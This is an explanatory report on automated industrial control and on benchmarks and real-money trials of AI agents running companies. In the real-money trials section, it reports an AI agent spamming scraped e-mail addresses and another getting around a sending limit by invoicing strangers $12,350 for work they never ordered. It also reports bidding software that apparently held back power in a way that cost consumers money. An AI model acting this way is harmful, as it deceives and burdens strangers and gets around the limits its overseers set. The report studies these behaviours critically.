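If the valve can move by only 3 points a minute, the best plan changes to opening it by 3 points now and 2 later. The controller makes the first move and predicts that the heater will be 7 degrees short a minute later. But colder material arrives, and the thermometer shows a shortfall of 8 degrees. The controller discards the old plan and calculates a new one. The first move will still add 3 degrees, leaving 5 to make up, so the controller opens the valve by 2.5 points instead of 2.

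Engineers at Shell first used a controller of this type in 1973, and a French group led by Jacques Richalet described another in 1976. Early users put them on catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. By the mid-1990s, companies had installed more than 2,000 of them.

Richalet's group explained that steadier temperatures make money mainly by letting a plant run closer to a limit. If a reactor must stay below 500 degrees and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 4, a cautious operator might aim for 488, three standard deviations below the limit. Halving the variation allows a target of 494, which may yield more product. Qin and Badgwell report that one early distillation controller earned an extra $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of a lighter product.

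The engineers have to decide how heavily to penalise valve movements, much as a trading firm decides how heavily to penalise risk. They have an advantage over a chief executive because they can move a valve and see how the plant responds.

### The column at Yokkaichi

Some processes are too difficult to control with these methods. At its Yokkaichi plant in Japan, ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. They had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional controllers.

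ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the program in it. Then, for six months, operators reviewed the program's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

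In January 2022 the program took direct control for 35 days, with no manual takeover and no substandard product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that some operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. ENEOS formally adopted it after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control, though that figure covers only the steam for maintaining the liquid level in one column.

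By 2026 the program had been in use for more than four years. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 140,000 adjustments in that time. Fixed rules limit what the program can do, the plant's ordinary alarms and safety systems still work, and operators can return to conventional control at any time.

In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several learned controllers were jointly running a larger process, the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports early savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in power. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system at the time.

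Other suppliers sell similar systems. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024), the American company Imubit says it has more than 90 AI applications in direct control of industrial processes, and that they add 30 to 50 cents to a refinery's margin on each barrel. At a refinery processing 200,000 barrels a day, that would be worth $22 million to $37 million a year.

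### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google gave software control of cooling in several data centres because checking and applying the software's recommendations took operators too much work. An AI system began recommending settings in 2016, and by 2018 a new version was applying them itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes the new version read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many possible actions and picked the best one that met its safety limits. A separate system on site checked each instruction before carrying it out.

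The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. The baseline was the data centres' past performance, so other changes at the sites could have contributed.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test of a similar program, at a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the program and a conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. Cooling used 9% less energy under the program at one site and 13% less at the other.

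The objective, to use as little energy as possible, was much easier to write down than the limits. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on what the program could do and 24 on the conditions it had to maintain. Building managers could easily recognise a violation but struggled to list every possible one in advance. Some combinations of their rules left the program with no permitted action.

Luo and colleagues also did not automate the order in which the chillers switched on and off. That order could change only every few weeks, and the chillers had to share the work fairly evenly over that time. The researchers left this decision out because the program would have had to predict weeks ahead, while most of its other actions took effect far sooner.

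Learned cooling has spread since then. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports energy and water savings. But Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may tell operators little about what they could save themselves. Ullah, Begum and Ullah's *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews 28 studies of control methods, of which 18 used only simulations and five tested their methods on physical equipment or in a working data centre.

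### Blast furnaces

A blast furnace is harder to control than a cooling plant, because it responds slowly and nobody can measure conditions at its core directly. In April 2026 the Chinese steelmaker Baosteel launched an AI system that forecasts a furnace's temperature two hours ahead. Shanghai Jiao Tong University puts its accuracy at over 90%, up from 70% in early 2024, and says all four furnaces at Baosteel's Baoshan works in Shanghai were about to run under full AI control. Huawei, one of the developers, says the model turns its forecasts into operating suggestions, so operators may still do more than "full AI control" implies.

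The university expects each furnace to save more than 10 million yuan a year, or about $1.4 million. Over a lining's 20-year life, that adds up to roughly a tenth of the typical cost of a reline. A bad decision about whether to reline could easily wipe out the savings from good control.

At POSCO's Pohang works, software can regulate the No. 4 blast furnace, but people decided to keep the furnace. The company restarted it in 2024 after a $382 million upgrade, and KED Global's *POSCO restarts furnace after upgrade with smart system* reports that the software can now predict the furnace's results and adjust its operation. At the restart ceremony, the chairman said he wanted the furnace to help POSCO become a company that lasts 100 years.

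People also still do some of the most dangerous work. In June 2026, POSCO was testing humanoid robots because workers had to sample molten iron and measure its temperature by hand, according to Asia Economy's *Robot Stands by the Blast Furnace, AI Sits in the Control Room*.

### Batteries that trade

A large grid battery is an industrial asset with an objective very like a trading firm's. It charges when power is cheap and sells when it is expensive. In eastern Australia, where an auction sets the price every five minutes, software bids on behalf of the batteries. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies this software.

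A battery's owner can offer its power at up to ten prices. The owner has to fix those prices the day before, but can change the quantity offered at each price until shortly before the auction. The software mainly has to work out what the stored energy is worth. If the forecast price is $250 per megawatt-hour at 7 p.m., and the battery can't recharge before then, the software shouldn't sell that energy for $150 at 5 p.m. The more energy the battery holds, the less the last unit is worth, just as the dealer in Avellaneda and Stoikov's model values a share less when it already owns many.

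Battery owners set limits on how much risk the bidding software can take and how far it can run the battery down. Other limits protect the battery's warranty or slow its wear, which today's revenue doesn't reflect. The software builds and submits bids within those limits, and Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override it, because the calculations are so complex.

Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify. To find out whose profit the software was maximising, he recalculated the auction as if power it had priced too high to sell had been offered at the market price. Suppose the extra sale would have earned the battery's owner $300 but lowered the market price, costing other owners with the same software $400. Software that maximised only the owner's profit would make the sale, but software that counted each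 dollar the others lost as more than 75 cents of the owner's profit would hold the power back.

Eschenbaum found that batteries did pass up profitable sales like this during the evening peak, as if the weight were close to 1. They did so only where one product controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. As a check, he replaced the batteries sharing the software with 500 matched groups that used other software, and none explained the bids as well. He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stay the same.

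The study infers this from the bids, so it does not show whether anyone designed the software to behave this way. Its evidence is still much closer to real markets than that from Dou and colleagues' simulated traders, which also learned to hold back. It shows that a fast, precise score doesn't guarantee that a program serves its owner's interests. The owner sees the battery's revenue but would have to rerun the auction to find out how much more it could have earned.

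Battery software has also begun to address investment decisions. *Sizing of Battery Considering Renewable Energy Bidding Strategy with Reinforcement Learning* (Mantani, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that adjusts the size of the battery while it learns how to bid. This is possible because a computer can quickly simulate how trading would have gone with batteries of different sizes. The buyer still has to judge whether future prices will resemble the ones in the simulation.

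### Factories without lights

A "lights-out" factory can run in the dark because nobody works on the production floor. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, runs the best-known example. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) reports that robots at FANUC's factory near Mount Fuji have built other robots around the clock since 2001, without lighting, heating or human supervision.

FANUC has automated production, but its engineers still design the robots, and its managers decide which models to make, what to charge and whether to build another factory. Robots have been running a factory by themselves there for about 25 years, and software still doesn't run the business, which suggests that the first doesn't naturally lead to the second.

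### Where automation has stopped

Across these cases, companies have automated decisions whose results appear quickly and whose limits people can write down. When a decision also has slow effects, people usually set a limit on those effects for the software to follow, as battery owners do with wear. This works as long as somebody knows roughly what the limit should be.

Since 2022, automation has extended mostly to processes that are harder to control, and less to decisions whose results take longer to arrive. Learned controllers now run equipment that older methods could not handle, and their use has spread from a single column to a large part of a gas plant. Steelmakers are automating furnaces that once depended on experienced operators' judgement. In nearly all of these cases, the software still acts on results that arrive within a day.

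Most of a chief executive's main decisions have neither fast results nor known limits. Even the managers of a cooling system struggled to list their limits, so nobody could list everything the builders of a new steel plant must avoid. A language-model agent that understood a board's loose instructions might need a less complete list, but it would wait just as long for the results.

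## How AI agents have done when put in charge of companies

By 2026 researchers were testing AI agents on decisions that factory automation leaves to people, such as what to sell, what to charge and how much to invest. Most of these trials used simulated companies, where a test can cover years of business, and a few used very small amounts of real money. The coffee roasters and vending machines described earlier showed how agents treat a target. The trials below mainly test how well agents manage a company.

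### A software start-up for 500 days

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) of Princeton University put agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

Each week, the agent makes its decisions by writing and running short programs. It can set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and customer support, rent computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can see every order, payment and cancellation in a database, but not how satisfied the customers are or how much they would pay. At the start of each week it loses its record of what it has done, except for what it has written in a memory file.

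The simulation makes many consequences arrive late. Each customer compares the quality of the product with the quality they expect at that price, and the gap feeds into their satisfaction, S, through a moving average:

new S = λ × old S + (1 − λ) × today's gap

If λ were 0.9 and quality fell permanently, only about half of the damage would show up in satisfaction after a week. Unhappy customers then hurt the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers later. Rivals also copy the company. If an agent has raised the general quality of its product by 10 points, a rival's launch can raise customers' expectations by 2 to 5 points. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy.

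Chen and colleagues tested 16 models with three runs each. These are the results for some of them:

| Who ran the company | Final cash in the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no AI | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 of 3 |
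| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No run finished | 3 of 3 |

Across all the models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. For 13 of the 16 models, even the best run left the owner with less than the original $1 million.

The simple fixed rule charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and targets one group of customers throughout. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and stops most optional spending if cash falls to $100,000.

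The comparison favors the rule, however, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market they used to test the agents, and kept the most profitable. The rule also had the best advertising channel for its customers built in, while the agents had to find it. A rule without these advantages might have earned much less. Still, a fairly simple strategy could reach $15 million in this market, and most of the agents ended up losing money.

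Every run used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so the results describe one market. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often a model goes bankrupt, because one bankruptcy in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The difficulty of planning over 500 days cannot be the only reason for the agents' poor results. Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period, and none of the models they tried finished above its starting balance. But a profit in 50 days may be very hard for anyone to make, since the company starts with no customers and has to spend money before it earns any. In its best 500-day run, Claude Fable 5 had lost 37% of the owner's money by day 30, leaving about $626,000, but it went on to make $12.6 million.

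Competition also made the task much harder, at least for the one model the researchers tested without the rival. The software around a model affected results too, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when run through their makers' own coding programs than through the researchers' simple set-up.

The stronger agents differed from the weaker ones in ways that make business sense. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the best channel than they would have by choosing at random, and they forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three of the weak models. Claude Fable 5 aimed 88% of its development spending at particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Chen and colleagues compared only a handful of models in this way, so these differences may not explain the scores.

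Two of the three most profitable companies lost all their customers well before the end. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fast and then let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 had none left by around the middle of its run. The score counts only the cash on day 500, so a healthy company with loyal customers scores no higher than one with no customers and the same bank balance, though a human owner would see a large difference between them. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week, so its result looks better than its $1.3 million gap with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

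### Eight companies in one market

Newer models have done better against a fixed rule, though most agents still lose to one. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies, most of them run by different language models, in the same market for 500 days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of stock. Every seven days, its agent can change prices, orders, marketing, research and capacity. New stock takes five to ten days to arrive, and new capacity takes three to seven weeks. The score is the final cash plus what the unsold stock would fetch, minus the starting value.

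GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, or 23% of what it started with. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $98,000, and Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained $8,000. The fixed rule lost $47,000, and the other five models all lost more, including Claude Sonnet 5, which lost $314,000. Of the 216 company results in the main test, 145 were losses, but only 16 were bankruptcies.

This rule is a fairer opponent than the one in Chen and colleagues' simulation. Yan and colleagues chose it using 75 separate simulated worlds, then ran the test in markets with three different seeds. Each model's average covers 24 results, but these come from only three seeds and from overlapping groups of rivals, so they contain less information than 24 independent trials would.

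Yan and colleagues also measured each agent's effect on its competitors by rerunning the same market with the fixed rule in the agent's place. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more than the rule did, but its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less than they had against the rule. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the rule, and its rivals together also earned $350,000 more. Based on the accounts, the researchers hypothesize that GPT-5.6 Sol took sales from its rivals, whereas rivals facing GPT-6 Astra cut their spending by more than they lost in sales.

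The owner of a single company would probably have preferred GPT-5.6 Sol on these figures, but an owner with an agent in charge of several competing companies, as in the conglomerate Byrnes imagines, would have much preferred GPT-6 Astra.

Which model wins also depends on the market. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has an agent run up to four online shops for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers and working out hidden costs and demand. The strongest model was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which improved over the year. Alibaba makes Qwen, and the simulation draws on data from Alibaba's shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, so the model's training might have covered that market unusually well.

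### Eleven years as a finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower job over a longer period. In its simulation, EnterpriseArena, an agent serves as chief financial officer of a lending business for 132 months. If the company's cash is negative in any month, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise, the more valuable the company is at the end, the higher the agent's score.

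Each month, the agent can look up some information but take only one action. It can close the books, which gives an accurate picture of the company's finances, ask for money as a loan or in exchange for shares, or wait. Closing the books means it can't ask for money that month, but an agent that never closes them has to work from old reports and incomplete information.

Money also takes one to six months to arrive after an investor or lender agrees, and the company gets 70% to 100% of what it asked for. If each delay is equally likely, a company with three months of cash that asks today and is approved has an even chance of running out before the money comes. Loans are easier to get than share capital, but the interest makes every later month harder to survive.

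Only 16% of the runs lasted all 132 months, but this could happen even if the agents rarely made bad decisions. A company with a constant 1.4% chance of failing each month has only a 16% chance of surviving for 11 years. An executive in this job therefore has to avoid rare fatal mistakes for a very long time, as well as do well in a typical month.

Model size did not help much. Han and colleagues found that a model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, did far better than one with 397 billion. The small model survived in 80% of its runs, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perhaps the small model consistently did one useful thing, such as raising money early, that mattered more in this simulation than general ability. The 11 models in this study were older than those in the other tests, so the figures may understate what agents can do now.

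### Twenty years as a football manager

Another simulation, *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models a football club to run, and every model lasted for 20 years. The agent buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, picks the team, and invests in facilities and a youth academy that pay off years later. It answers to a board that can fire it. The simulation pauses for decisions about 19 times a season. Each time, the agent starts a new conversation with a summary of the club's position and whatever it has written in its notebook.

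All 15 models kept their clubs going to the end when they played against clubs run by scripts. Three simple programs did the same job, and their clubs died out in seven of nine runs. Two of these programs are weak comparisons, because one acted at random and the other did nothing, but the third followed a sensible set of management rules.

The contrast with the finance chief is smaller than it looks, because a manager who was fired or went broke in the football simulation could restart up to three times, with a lower score. In EnterpriseArena, a single month of negative cash ended the run. Wang and colleagues mention one small model that was sacked in every football run. When the 15 models and one script competed in the same league, the script and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, used up their restarts and dropped out.

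Six people who had never tried the game also played, and four of them were fired for good. The best of the six tied with the model in 13th place. This is evidence that the job is hard for beginners, but it doesn't show how the models would compare with an experienced manager.

This simulation is the most relevant to decisions about a furnace lining because it runs for 20 years, about as long as a lining lasts. On one seed, Wang and colleagues found that the models' ranking after five years barely predicted their final ranking, with a correlation of only 0.19. The correlation reached 0.78 after 15 years. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th.

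The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, started an average of 2.4 facility or academy projects a season for most of the game, and 0.8 a season in the last four years. Across all the models, cutting back on investments with slow returns near the end was the behaviour most closely linked to a high score. This is sensible in the game, because nothing after year 20 counts, but owners of a real company fear the same behaviour from an executive close to retirement, who has little reason to pay for a furnace that a successor will run. The agents that best fitted their investment to the scoring would need the closest monitoring under a contract with a fixed end date.

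Some agents identified what they should do but did not do it. In the shared league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and made a similar note in year 19. It finished with about 2.1 billion game credits unspent. Holding cash seems safe in any single season, but the disadvantage builds up over many seasons.

The models were also poor at learning prices. A script that could see the lowest price each seller would accept needed one offer to buy a player, while the typical model needed 30 and the best needed nine. Each rejected offer raised the hidden price, so the models paid more because they had failed to learn from hundreds of earlier rejections.

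### Goods that are already on the way

None of those simulated companies has to run a production line. A classroom exercise called the beer game comes a little closer, because it covers a supply chain from a shop back to a brewery. Each player runs one stage and orders from the next, and deliveries take weeks. In 1989 the management researcher John Sterman showed that people playing it give too little weight to goods they have already ordered. AI agents made the same error in an April 2026 study.

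To illustrate the error, suppose a shop sells 100 cases a week, has 150 in stock and wants 200. Deliveries take four weeks. The shop should order 150 cases once, to replace the week's sales and make up the shortfall of 50, and then go back to 100. If the manager forgets what is on the way, the stock still looks 50 short each week until the first delivery of extra cases, so the manager orders an extra 50 four times. When they have all arrived, the shop has 350 cases, which is 150 too many.

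Steelmakers face the same temptation when they build plants, on a much larger scale. When steel is scarce, building furnaces looks attractive to every producer at once, but the furnaces take years to finish. An agent that gives too little weight to cases of beer in transit could do the same with furnaces that it and its rivals are already building. The study did not test this, and an agent with a good spreadsheet should be able to avoid the mistake in a simple case.

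*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) looks at a related problem in a small business, where an agent's purchases affect the sales data it sees later. If a shop orders 50 coats and sells them all, its records cannot show whether 60 people wanted one or 200 did. So an agent that always orders cautiously will never find out that it is too cautious, much like Dou and colleagues' simulated traders.

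Factory-simulator, from November 2026, finally brings agents into a factory, one that makes electronics. But electronics firms can replace much of their equipment within a few years, and they don't have a furnace that has to keep burning for two decades.

### Real money for three days

The trials with real money have gone badly so far. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer, a bank account, an e-mail address and a way to take card payments. Their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." After 72 hours, their only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself.

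The agents' combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740. The larger expense was running the models, which cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. Each business would have had to earn more than its starting capital in three days just to cover that cost. Several agents spent much of the time doing nothing, and one was idle for more than 40 hours straight.

Two of the agents caused harm. Grok 4.5 set up a CV-rewriting service, collected e-mail addresses from an online forum for job seekers, and e-mailed them so often that one recipient publicly complained of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 offered software quality checks. When its e-mail provider limited how much it could send, it began issuing invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver those. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs early and cancelled the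 invoices.

Qwen 3.8 had considered whether sending an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive, and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. If its owner had judged it by the value of invoices sent, it would have been easily the most successful of the seven.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which the model took over an existing phone app business for 24 hours. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, there was no new revenue, and the lab puts the loss at $447. The agent made several useful changes to the software but could not find a way to reach customers.

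All these figures come from Bottleneck Labs itself, which gets more attention from spectacular failures than from dull ones. But it has published the complete record of what each of the seven agents did, so readers can check its account.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, used newer models and more money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). The rules banned unsolicited messages, and with them the methods that had caused most of the trouble in the earlier experiment. The agents also had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

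All 15 businesses lost money. These totals come from the results that Andon Labs lists for each one:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least money, though it sold nothing. Faisal reports that it spent $65 per business on advertising, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, with products that included translations and funeral programmes, but lost more than twice as much. The gap between the two models' average losses is about 1.3 standard errors, so luck could account for it. An owner who could wait a year might well prefer Claude Fable 5.2 because it had found some customers.

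Three days is also a very short time to judge a new business. The most successful simulated start-up was still running a large loss after a month, and many ordinary shops lose money in their first week. These trials show that current agents can't quickly make a profit from a small sum, and that some will annoy or deceive strangers while trying. They give little indication of how the same businesses would be doing after a year.

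Andon Labs runs Pion, the platform for autonomous companies on which these businesses operated, so it has an interest in agents succeeding. Its report of 15 losses is therefore more believable than a report of 15 profits would have been.

### Businesses with premises, and businesses with a past

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Running either is closer to ordinary management than running a website is. A café has rent, opening hours, food that spoils and people who do the physical work, and its manager can't reset the business after a bad month.

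The AI-run shops that Andon Labs set up are much harder to learn from, though. With one shop, nobody can separate the effect of the agent's management from that of the location, the staff or the season. Some people may also come in because an AI runs the shop, which would raise sales however well it was managed, and that boost would disappear if every shop had an AI manager. Andon Labs' own accounts of how well the shops are doing are also not independent, since it set them up.

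Skyfall AI instead bought three online businesses that were already operating. As their owner, it has an obvious interest in reporting good results.

Higher revenue would be weak evidence in any case, since revenue can rise while profit falls. If the agent spent an extra $1,500 a month on advertising to raise monthly sales from $1,000 to $2,000, the business would be worse off even before paying for the goods. A small online shop's sales can also double because of a holiday or one popular post, so Skyfall AI would need to compare the agent's results with those of similar businesses run by people.

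A human owner also still made the critical decisions, an arrangement that resembles a trading firm's. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the agent's contribution harder to judge. If the agent wrote the product descriptions and the owner chose the prices, both would deserve some credit for any growth.

### How far these companies are from a steelworks

The 22 new businesses that Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs funded had $17,100 of capital in total, while relining one blast furnace costs about $300 million. Small businesses can still be a useful test, since an agent that can't price a translation is unlikely to price a power contract well. But they let an agent change course often and at little expense. It can close a website and open another the same day, and it never has to commit to anything it can't undo.

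The simulations leave out much of what steel executives spend their time on. Chen and colleagues omitted legal compliance and fundraising, and Yan and colleagues omitted financing, labour markets and regulation. An agent could rank first in both simulations without facing a decision like the one at Middletown, which involved a federal grant and an uncertain supply of hydrogen.

Simulated customers also follow fixed equations. An agent that works out the equations will do well, and a fixed rule tuned on the same market will do even better. Real steel buyers change their minds for reasons no programmer wrote down, which might favour an agent that can reason about new situations over any fixed rule. So agents may compare better with fixed rules in a real market than they did in simulations. Yan and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their results carry over to real firms.

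The real trials were also unusually harsh because most of the agents had to build a company from nothing. They failed mainly because they could not find customers. A new chief executive at a steelworks inherits customers, contracts, engineers and a plant that already makes steel. That job is closer to what Skyfall AI's agents were given, and it may well be easier to do passably. A bad executive could also go unnoticed there for a long time, because several thousand experienced people would keep the furnaces running and the orders going out whatever the agent decided about the next twenty years.
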